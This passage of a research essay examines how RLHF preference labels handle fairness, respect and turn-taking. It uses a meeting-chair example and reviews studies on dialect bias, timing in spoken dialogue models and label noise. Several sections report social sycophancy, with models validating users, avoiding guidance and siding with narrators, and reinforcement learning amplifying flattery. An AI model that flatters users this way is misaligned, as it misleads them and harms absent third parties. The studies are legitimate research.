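All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of a reply above its translation, even when the prompt was in African American Language. The evidence from human-written text is weaker. Some models favoured mainstream English, a slightly larger number favoured African American Language, and many had no strong preference. These texts came mainly from social media and had no prompts, so they differ from what reward models usually score. The translations may sound odd, and a reward model might penalise awkward text in any dialect. Speakers rated one of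 the two sets of translation rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

The loss of accuracy seems harder to defend than the preference for replies in mainstream English. Speakers of African American Language don't necessarily want a chatbot to imitate it, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that did so as less desirable. But a chair also has to report what people said. If its minutes quoted Ruth word for word and rewrote a colleague's remarks in mainstream English, the colleague could reasonably take this as a public correction.

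### Courtesy, deference and taking someone seriously

Respect can mean courtesy, deference or taking someone seriously, and a comparison gives the reward model no information about which of these the labeller had in mind. A courteous chair would word the correction of Omar's budget figure so that he did not look foolish. A thoroughly deferential chair would give way to him and let the wrong figure stand. A chair who took Omar seriously would treat what he says as worth checking and answering, and so would tell him that the figure is out of date.

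Being courteous to someone is different from taking them seriously. Suppose Omar gives a wrong figure in a meeting. If the chair says "Great point, Omar" and then quietly uses the right figure, the chair is courteous but doesn't take him seriously. "Omar, that's wrong. Please check before you speak" is rude, but it does at least answer him.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied "social sycophancy", which they define as an AI system protecting a user's "face" too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of the image of oneself that a person wants others to accept. A system can protect it by praising and agreeing with the user, or by avoiding anything that would challenge them.

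Labellers can find it hard to tell good support from flattery because both can consist of the same words. "It makes sense that you were frustrated" is kind to someone whose colleagues ignored them, but misleading to someone who shouted at a colleague over nothing. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors alone cannot solve this problem, because somebody first has to decide where legitimate support ends.

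### How far models side with the user

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice. They used another model, GPT-4o, to label whether each reply validated the user's feelings, avoided clear guidance, or left the user's description of the problem unchallenged. On a sample of replies, its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

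The models validated the user in 72% of their replies, compared with 22% for people who had answered the same requests. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and left the user's framing unchallenged in 88%, compared with 60%. Some of this may be kindness. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the benchmark for counting warmth as sycophancy, and reports that deliberately cold replies pass the benchmark's tests even though most of them offer too little validation or the wrong kind.

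Another of Cheng and colleagues' tests is less open to this objection. It uses conflicts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a dispute and readers decide whether they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 1,591 posts in which readers had found the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. The models judged each version separately and could answer only whether the narrator was at fault. On average, they found neither narrator at fault in 48% of the conflicts. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

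This design helps because nobody has to decide which norms a model should follow. A model that applies strict norms of family loyalty and one that applies relaxed norms may blame different people, but neither model's verdict should change when the other person tells the story. The test is imperfect because a model's norms might imply that nobody was at fault, which may explain some of the 48%.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, sided with both parties less often.

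### Do comparisons reward flattery?

Cheng and colleagues also looked for flattery in the comparisons that developers use for training. In three datasets with 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user and 58% were indirect, compared with 33% and 54% of the rejected replies. The differences were in the same direction in 10,000 pairs from a fourth dataset. But preferred and rejected replies were about equally likely to accept the user's framing. These comparisons therefore slightly reward validation and indirectness, but give almost no signal about whether to question somebody's account, which is often part of taking that person seriously.

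Small differences can matter because reinforcement learning enlarges them. Suppose labellers choose a flattering reply over an equally useful plain one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering reply's score is then higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2 points. If the two replies started out equally likely and β is 0.1, the theoretically optimal policy flatters about 88% of the time, though actual training may stop short of that. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence for such amplification was mostly observational and did not cleanly separate the effects of the learned reward and the training algorithm.

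The best recent evidence suggests that models acquire most of their sycophancy before they are trained on comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Scores on the *ELEPHANT* measures rose from 41–53% to roughly 75–84% by the end of the stage in which models imitate example answers. Training on comparisons then changed the scores by at most 4 points, and lowered them for two of the three models. Across three different benchmarks, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases.

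This weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it from them, but the comparisons may still contribute. In all three model families, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. The models were small, and they learned from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so Yang and colleagues could not rule out that some of the flattery originally came from comparisons.

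### Judging the respect owed to someone absent

Suppose Jonas asks the chair after the meeting whether he was wrong to cut Mei off. The chair could tell him that he was only keeping everyone on schedule, or it could tell him that Mei had twice tried to speak and that he should apologise. If Jonas is the labeller, he has an obvious reason to prefer the first answer, which spares him an apology.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought the replies were better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

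An exploratory analysis suggests why the flattered person is a poor judge. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Nothing in the reply would therefore remind Jonas of Mei, and if the chair relied on his account alone, it would have only what he chose to tell it about her. Asking him whether the reply was fair wouldn't help much either, because participants often described the flattering chatbots as "fair" or "objective". Mei knows what it was like to be interrupted, but she never sees the reply, so she can't label it.

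An outside labeller would be less biased. But in two further experiments, participants who only imagined being the person at fault still rated the endorsing replies higher. Asking outsiders to choose the reply the user would like best could therefore bring back much of Jonas's bias.

The chair could still speak kindly to Jonas while telling him to apologise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots, raises the worry that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. But one of the experiments with imagined conflicts varied tone and endorsement separately. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, while endorsement had a large effect on both.

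Comparisons can teach part of fairness and respect if the labels come from people outside the dispute. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues built pairs of replies in which the preferred one validated the user only if human advisers had. Llama-3-8B's rate of validating users whom Reddit readers had blamed was 58 percentage points above the human rate before training on these pairs and 3 points below it afterwards. The same approach barely changed how often the model accepted a user's framing, perhaps because questioning a story requires some idea of what the user has left out.

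The chair has an advantage because the transcript records both of Mei's attempts to speak. A labeller can reject a reply that ignores those attempts only if the developer supplies the transcript along with Jonas's question.

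## Why is turn-taking hard to learn from comparisons?

A labeller with the transcript can point to each time Jonas interrupts Mei. Turn-taking can also go wrong without any such incident. A chair can give Ruth the floor ten times in a row, with a decent reason every time, while Mei never speaks. As with Jonas and the expenses, the unfairness lies in the sequence of decisions, but an ordinary comparison covers only one.

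### Ten reasonable decisions

Suppose Ruth and Mei both want to speak at ten points in a meeting, and at each point "Ruth, go ahead" and "Mei, go ahead" are equally good. One chair alternates between them, so each speaks five times, while another always picks Ruth. Labellers who see one point at a time have no reason to prefer either name, so they split about evenly, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two remarks the same score. Both chairs then get the same total score over the ten turns.

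Training on that reward wouldn't make the chair neutral. When two remarks earn the same reward, the best policy under the drift penalty chooses between them in the same proportions as the starting model. If the starting model gives Ruth the floor 80% of the time, perhaps because heads of department do most of the talking in its training text, the trained chair will too. In meetings with ten turns, Mei would get two on average, and in about one meeting in nine she would get none.

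Developers could ask labellers to compare whole stretches of a meeting instead. Labellers would probably prefer the alternating one, but this doesn't help if the reward model still scores each turn separately and adds up the scores. Take just two turns, and write RM for Ruth followed by Mei. Whatever score the model gives each name in each position,

score(RM) + score(MR) = score(RR) + score(MM)

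because both sides contain Ruth's score and Mei's score once for the first turn and once for the second. If both alternating orders beat both repetitive ones, the left side would have to be larger. So no set of separate scores can express a preference for alternation, however many labels the developers collect.

The reward model therefore needs the earlier turns as input. With two speakers, the last turn is enough, because the model can award a point whenever the next turn goes to the person who did not just speak. With four speakers, Ruth and Omar could earn every point by alternating for an hour while Jonas and Mei never spoke, so the input has to go back far enough to show who has been left out.

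Counting turns isn't enough either. Ruth's eleven minutes might come in two turns, while Mei's four turns might amount to "yes", "yes", "sorry" and "no", so the model also needs timing. And it needs the other people's reactions. Omar may be quiet because he has nothing to add, and Mei because Jonas keeps talking over her. A transcript that leaves out half-finished words makes the two of them look alike. (Queues have a similar structure: seeing one person step up to the counter doesn't reveal whether they jumped the queue.)

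Comparisons of single remarks could work if the labeller and the reward model both had all of this information, but they often don't. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge compares two candidate turns by a speech system, and its instructions restrict it to the local context. This restriction seems reasonable for deciding whether a system talks over somebody, but a judge who sees only the last few seconds could not distinguish the chair who alternates from the one who always picks Ruth.

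*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested speech systems with and without earlier conversation, and found that it changed the timing of some systems' turns much more than others'. The paper also points out that the user in a recorded conversation keeps saying what they originally said, so the conversation may stop making sense once the system answers differently. Labelled meetings would have the same weakness. If a newly trained chair gives Mei the floor at minute five, the recording can't show what Ruth, Omar and Jonas would have said at minute six.

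### Teaching a system when to speak

Most experiments on training turn-taking involve one person talking to one AI system. They test whether the system starts and stops talking at the right moments, which is a narrower question than who gets a fair share of the conversation. The systems are "full-duplex", meaning they can listen while they speak, so the person and the system can interrupt each other.

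Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, trained Moshi, a spoken dialogue model, on comparisons about timing as well as content. Many users talked to Moshi about whatever they liked, and a language model then picked out bad replies and wrote better ones. A separate program detected interruptions and long silences, because language models don't always judge timing reliably. When Moshi had cut a user off, the preferred reply was one that began after the user had finished. The labels came from an AI judge and a program, so the method would count as RLHF only in a loose sense.

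This produced 154,301 comparisons with no overlap in context. Only the timing was wrong in 57% of them, only the content in 20%, and both in 23%. Training Moshi on a selection of 93,490 comparisons raised its average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions from 36.1% to 39.2%, and its average score on two safety tests from 70.9% to 77.8%.

Moshi also became more talkative after training, which is the more interesting result for the meeting chair. In 82% of the comparisons where only timing was wrong, Moshi failed to answer in time, and in the other 18% it cut the user off. Wu and colleagues counted how many words Moshi produced before reaching a fixed amount of padding, the filler it generates when it has no word to say. The count rose from 21 before training to 26 after training on the interruptions alone, and to 88 after training on the silences alone. Combining the two sets only lowered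 it to 87.

Each comparison about a silence may have been right, since Moshi should have answered at that moment, but together they made it talk too much. Wu and colleagues discarded many of these comparisons, which brought the count down to 51 in their final version. A chair trained mainly on complaints that it failed to step in could easily learn to step in too often.

Human raters preferred the trained Moshi in conversations of about 30 seconds, finding it more coherent, engaging and relevant. Longer conversations showed more trade-offs among these qualities. Wu and colleagues note that their comparisons mostly dealt with the first bad reply in a conversation. The raters worked from transcripts, so their ratings are weak evidence about whether Moshi's timing was polite.

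Developers can also write the rewards for timing by hand. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi in four skills using short clips from recordings of two people talking. They rewarded it for staying silent while the user paused, replying promptly once the user had finished, responding quickly to an interruption, and giving backchannels, the short signals such as "uh-huh" that show someone is listening. A language model also scored the content of Moshi's replies, because content can suffer badly when training concentrates on timing. In *ASPIRin*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that standard reinforcement learning on timing led to severe repetition, so they trained the decision of when to speak separately from the choice of words.

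After training on telephone conversations, Ohashi and colleagues' version of Moshi took its turn 97% of the time when the user had finished, up from 74%. It spoke during 23% of artificial pauses, down from 45%. The improvement was smaller for pauses from real conversations, from 53% to 42%. *SteerDuplex* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut another system's interruptions during artificial pauses from 26.5% to 9%. A chair spends most of a meeting hearing speech meant for somebody else, and the same training improved the system's rate of recovery after such speech only from 42% to 48%.

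Waiting through pauses and answering promptly conflict because a pause and a finished turn both begin with silence. When Ohashi and colleagues left out the clips of pauses, Moshi answered faster but spoke during 74% of real pauses instead of 42%. When they left out the clips of finished turns, it spoke during only 29% of pauses but took 0.30 seconds to reply instead of 0.12. Removing the conversation before each clip also made Moshi worse at handling pauses and longer dialogues. All of these evaluations were automatic. Ohashi and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rewards may not cover other aspects of conversation and may become harder to manage as their number grows.

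### Can a model recognise bad timing?

A learned reward model could replace the hand-written rules if it recognised bad timing reliably. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, built one for conversations between two speakers. They distinguish four timing errors, which a chair could make as follows:

| Error | Example in the meeting |
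|---|---|
| Inappropriate barge-in | Omar pauses to look for a figure and the chair starts talking |
| Overly deferential ceding | Mei says "mm-hm" and the chair breaks off its explanation |
| Delayed turn transition | Ruth asks the chair a question and it takes several seconds to answer |
| Ignored interruption | Jonas asks the chair to stop and it reads out the rest of the agenda |

The model analyses content and timing separately, then labels the whole conversation 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. Because it labels conversations individually instead of comparing them, it can give two bad conversations a 0 without ranking one above the other.

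Chen and colleagues trained a model on 6,361 synthetic dialogues and 389 real ones. It judged 98.5% of new synthetic dialogues correctly, but only 86.8% of conversations between people and 77.3% of conversations between people and machines. The last figure comes from 44 dialogues, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 63% to 87%. Without real conversations in the final stage of training, accuracy on the same 44 dialogues was 56.8%, not much better than guessing. Synthetic dialogues are easy to label because the developers decide where the errors go, but those errors seem to be a poor substitute for the ones real systems make.

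The result for conversations between people should also be interpreted carefully, because most of those conversations were fluent and a judge that nearly always approves would score well. GPT-4o scored 92.5% on them, higher than the specialised model, although it missed most errors in a separate test. In one example, an assistant interrupted a user, and GPT-4o described the exchange as smooth. Newer models may be better judges, but a developer who wants AI labels for turn-taking would have to check this on real recordings. Chen and colleagues have not yet used their model as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how a policy would exploit its mistakes.

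They define an error as a systematic departure from the patterns of timing and meaning in large collections of conversations. This makes common behaviour the standard, even though a norm isn't a statistical average. If the speakers in those collections often talked over junior colleagues, a chair that talked over Omar would not be making an error under this definition.

### When is a silence rude?

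Even a perfect record of who spoke when would not be enough to tell what is rude, because that also depends on what the speaker wants. Suppose Ruth says "So what do we do about the budget?" and the chair waits two seconds. The wait is a little rude if she wants an answer, but if she is thinking aloud, answering immediately would be rude.

In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) built a benchmark around this problem from 9,728 moments, most of them from recorded conversations. At least three annotators judged what the speaker was doing at each moment, such as seeking an immediate answer, inviting reflection, asking a rhetorical question or holding the floor. People replied within a second 78% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, 12% when the question called for reflection and 7% when it was rhetorical. Moshi replied that quickly at least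 95% of the time in each of the three cases.

The systems were also too reluctant to overlap. When a speaker invited a signal such as "uh-huh", people began it before the speaker had finished in 63% of cases, compared with 14% for the best system. Older benchmarks miss both failures because they reward staying silent until the speaker finishes and then replying quickly. Moshi ranked second out of eleven systems on one of them, but tenth on the new benchmark. The best system scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people.

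These results matter for comparisons because the labeller may not know what the speaker intended. The preceding conversation alone left the intention ambiguous in 38% of cases. Knowing how the speaker usually pauses and holds the floor resolved more than half of these. Omar, in his first month, may pause for two seconds because he is looking for a number, while the same pause from Ruth means she has finished. A labeller who doesn't know them would have to guess, and labels from many such labellers would average over Omar's habits and Ruth's.

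Current systems make little use of information about a speaker's habits, even when they have it. When Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system the profile of a speaker with the opposite habits, the system's timing hardly changed, although people's timing did differ with the speaker.

Their standard is again how people usually behave, this time given the speaker's intention, and they fitted it to English recordings. Under this standard, not every silence counts as a failure, but it doesn't establish that the usual behaviour is considerate. The annotators also saw how each real conversation continued, so they could judge intentions with hindsight that a chair doesn't have.

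### More than one person to listen to

In a meeting, the chair also has to work out who each remark is for. In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech systems on 2,000 synthetic conversations in which three or four people shared an assistant called Aria. Aria had to answer when someone asked it for help, keep quiet when people were talking to each other, and stop if somebody else answered first.

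One of the eight was a version of Moshi that Ohashi and colleagues trained with their timing rewards. It kept quiet in about 48% of the moments that required silence, compared with 27% for ordinary Moshi. Training on conversations between two people therefore appears to carry over to larger groups to some extent, though the trained version still spoke in about half of the moments that required silence, which is far too often for a chair. It was worse than ordinary Moshi at giving way. When another person answered the question while it was speaking, it stopped about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary Moshi, although these percentages cover different cases for each system.

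MiniCPM-o 4.5 was the best system at keeping quiet. It did so 93% of the time and still responded to about 95% of requests. It stopped for another person's answer in 56% of cases. It usually spoke at the right time, but fewer than half of its answers were correct.

Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with the speakers' names, so it did not have to interpret audio. The model responded to 95% of requests that named Aria, but to only 30% of those where it had to infer from context that Aria was meant. People in meetings often leave out names because they can look at the person they are addressing, so a text transcript may lack the information the chair needs to tell who is being addressed.

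The benchmark tests whether the assistant joins in at the right time, but not whether it gives the others fair turns to speak. A system could get full marks and still call on Ruth every time when it chairs a discussion.

### Who goes first at a crossing

People also take turns at doors, junctions and crossings, usually without speaking. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50 points. If they collide, both lose all their points, plus a penalty of 100 for the vehicle and 150 for the pedestrian.

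Yang and colleagues identified three features of successful crossings in 3,456 games between people. The outcome became predictable early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the order reflected who had the advantage in position and speed.

They then trained two agents by reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for the task, and its estimated probability of collision settled at about 0.15. The other was also rewarded for making the outcome predictable, for yielding when the other player pressed ahead and pressing ahead when the other player yielded, and for raising the two players' combined prospects. Its collision probability fell to about 0.05. The agent with only the task reward still earned a fairly high score, but the players' combined score was notably lower, so it did well largely by leaving the other player worse off.

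This is good evidence that a task reward alone can produce inconsiderate behaviour, but weaker evidence that the particular norms caused the improvement. The second agent's reward also doubled the penalty for collision risk, which could explain part of it.

Agents that imitated the human games didn't solve the problem either, and did worse than one based on a language model with the three principles in its prompt. The agent that imitated only the best games did worse than those that also learned from less successful ones, possibly because the best games had no examples of recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues also asked language models to infer the other player's intention before acting. This had helped in games where players act in separate rounds, but it did not significantly reduce collisions here.

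The experiment deliberately excluded reciprocity from turn-taking. Players didn't know whom they were facing, and partners changed, so nobody could let another player go first and expect the favour back. The norm determines only who goes first in a single encounter. Even from equal starting positions, the vehicle was more likely to cross first, perhaps because it had less to lose in a collision.

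A similar norm in the meeting would favour Ruth. If she always spoke first and Mei always waited, the order would be predictable and reflect Ruth's rank, and they would never talk over each other. A reward for smooth coordination would then give the chair no reason to call on Mei first.

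## Do labels record norms, preferences or neither?

Even when labellers have the full transcript and know everybody's habits, developers still have to ask them a question, and the answer depends on the wording. Suppose the chair could correct Omar's budget figure in either of these ways:

Plain: "Omar, that's last year's figure. This year we have 12,000."

Padded: "Thanks, Omar, that's really helpful. I wonder if we should check whether that figure is the latest one?"

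A labeller asked "Which do you prefer?" may pick the plain remark because it saves time. Asked "Which is more respectful?", the same labeller may pick the padded one. Asked of each remark "Does this break the rule against humiliating people?", the labeller would probably say no both times. The labeller's views haven't changed, but a reward model would learn something different from each set of answers.

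Labellers asked for one overall rating have to decide for themselves how much each aspect counts, even in judgments simpler than fairness or respect. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how similar pairs of chatbot answers were, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. One pair got 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Across 90 pairs, both meaning and form contributed to the overall rating, but meaning counted for more.

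The right question to ask labellers depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that labellers may stand in for the developers, supply evidence, or have some authority of their own to decide how the system should behave. "Which best fits company policy?" is a suitable question for labellers who stand in for the developers. Asking whether most people would find a remark offensive treats labellers as a source of evidence about the community's standards. They have a say in the decision if they are asked whether the system should be allowed to make the remark.

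Suppose a team customarily waits for Ruth to speak first, and a labeller thinks this is unfair. The labeller should still report that calling on Mei first would seem rude to the team, but could choose Mei if given a say in the decision. If the labeller is asked only "Is this rude?", it is unclear whether the answer reflects the team's norm or the labeller's own preference.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how the wording of a question affected people's answers in a simple driving game. Participants learned how the game was scored and then compared short stretches of driving. They could judge a stretch by either of two standards, the points it had earned or the quality of the driver's decisions. The two can differ because a good route may not have earned its points yet. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?"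 with a question that favoured one standard moved answers towards it, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings. Training people to apply a standard worked better, though only one of the two standards carried over to a new game.

Labellers' preferences also depend on what they believe the AI system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives well. In their experiment, changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly changed their preferences. A labeller who doubts that the chair can stop Jonas once he starts talking might prefer that it never call on him, but that preference would be weak evidence of what Jonas is owed.

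### Describing a remark and judging it

Developers might try to avoid these problems by asking labellers only for facts, such as whether a remark contained an insult, and having software apply the rule that insults are forbidden. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this method doesn't reproduce the judgments people make when they apply a rule themselves.

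The researchers wrote rules for clothing in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each setting, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. In the descriptive condition, participants who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any was. In the normative condition, other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it and marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

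The descriptive labels implied more violations, although the two methods should agree because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The share of labellers whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on average for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments.

The average gap, ignoring its direction, was about 10 to 20 points according to the paper and 8 to 20 according to Zewe's *Study*, an MIT News article about it. The lower end of this range is not very informative because two groups of 20 people rarely split identically, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 13 points on an item that divides people evenly. But chance would not explain why the descriptive labels so consistently recorded more violations.

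Missing context doesn't explain the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues explained the purpose of the features to a third group, for example that the clothes should suit an office or school, but its labels still differed from the normative ones. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference either. Participants who applied the rule seemed to judge close cases leniently. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that people regard a factual mistake as only a wrong description of the world, whereas a mistaken accusation may harm somebody.

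They then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against the judgments of people who had applied the rules. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50% to 95% of the data was removed. In these settings, a few hundred labels from people who had applied the rules could be as useful for training as 2,000 descriptive labels.

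A chair trained on descriptive labels might therefore be too strict. Labellers could agree that "Omar, that's wrong. Please check before you speak" is embarrassing without thinking it breaks a rule against embarrassing people.

But the evidence is weaker for text, which is closer to what a chair produces. Only 3.5% of the forum comments received significantly different labels in the two conditions, no more than chance could produce at the 5% threshold used. The figure rose to about 10% when the descriptive labellers knew that the purpose was to identify respectful comments. Training on normative labels still raised accuracy on comments by about 5.5 points, but the results varied a lot between training runs.

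The participants also gave yes-or-no labels. Being equally lenient towards two remarks would not affect a comparison between them, because only the difference between the remarks counts. But the two conditions usually differed more on items that people disagreed about, so leniency could still change which remark is chosen.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Even a well-worded question will get answers from people who have no view on it. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this and later survey research to RLHF. They distinguish four kinds of answer and illustrate them with ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. In each example, the same person scored the same reply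 more than once:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Reply and scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 |
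| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be settled | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63, 85 |

A labeller who has to choose between "Let's move on" and "Let's continue" probably has no opinion. The same labeller may construct a preference when asked who should do the expenses, sparing Jonas one day after reading about his last two years and choosing him on another because he is quick. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding or discounting labels that reflect no real opinion (non-attitudes), improving questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fixing the task or screening labellers where there are artefacts.

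To see how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20%, but a check on a much larger pool of pairs gave 55%. In more than half of the 136 pairs the replies differed, so different scores may have been justified. In 44 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

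The classification was their own judgment, based partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the claim that people often lack settled views on such matters rests more on the older survey research than on these ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no repeated prompts, so they compared similar ones. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in other words. But the average ratings for those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so some people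 may have seen a real difference between them.

They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then simulated votes by five people, counting a prompt as harmful if the majority rated it above 50. Removing the half of the raters with the more variable ratings reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters also gave higher harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, so including the other half had made the results more lenient.

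The figure of 18.6% may be too high. According to an appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (about 11%) flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a small shift in ratings can flip a majority. Typical training data probably contains fewer.

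A more basic problem is that ratings can vary within a theme for good reasons. One prompt about self-harm may be much more dangerous than another, and a careful rater would score them far apart. Someone who considers every mention of self-harm dangerous would look more consistent, which might also explain why the consistent raters were stricter. Applied to meetings, this measure could favour a labeller who condemns every interruption over one who accepts an interruption to warn of a fire.

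### Asking the same person twice

Giving people exactly the same comparison again is more informative. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

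The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers less often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly divided. Keswani and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or dropped out early, so ordinary labellers may be less consistent.

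Some of these changes may have been improvements. A labeller who first assigns the expenses to Jonas, then thinks about his last two years and changes her mind, has a better-considered view the second time. A reward model trained on both answers would average that view with the one she gave up. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. They warn that choices alone reveal little about why people change their minds.

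Judgments of taste can also change over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question they had asked in the past, and one of the answers drew on stored information about them. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If the 75 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, but they came from only ten people, so the uncertainty is probably larger. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

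An agreement rate of 68% may look little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but it is compatible with a fairly strong preference. Suppose that ties are impossible and a person picks a given answer with probability p each time. The chance that two choices agree is then

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68, so people who pick their favourite 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time.

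### Does the noise average out?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that individual choices needn't be reliable as long as the average is. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for inconsistency, and turns an 80% preference into a score gap of log(80/20), or about 1.4. If each labeller picks the more respectful remark only 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 labellers will pick it about 98% of the time.

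Averages of human judgments can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measures people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers. Its developers repeatedly split the human judgments into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when advertisements were labelled as such and 0.966 when they were not.

This test cannot detect errors that both halves share. If labellers take "respectful" to mean "polite", both halves will favour a chair that says "Great point, Omar" and ignores his mistake. If 60% of labellers pick the wrong remark for this reason, a majority vote of 101 labellers will be wrong about 98% of the time. Repeating the comparisons won't help either, because someone who always misreads a word the same way will answer consistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

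Random guessing does less damage, but it can still distort the reward if it is more common on some questions than on others. Suppose labellers who have a view prefer a clear remark to a muddled one 80% of the time, and a respectful remark to a rude one equally often. All labellers have a view about clarity, but half have none about respect, so they guess. The respectful remark then wins only 65% of the time, and its reward advantage falls from 1.39 points to log(65/35), or 0.62. The reward model still ranks respect above rudeness. But if the scores for clarity and respect add up, a clear, rude remark beats a muddled, respectful one by 0.77 points, although labellers with views favoured clarity and respect equally often. If β is 0.1 and the two remarks start out equally probable, the trained policy would favour the rude one by about 2,000 to 1.

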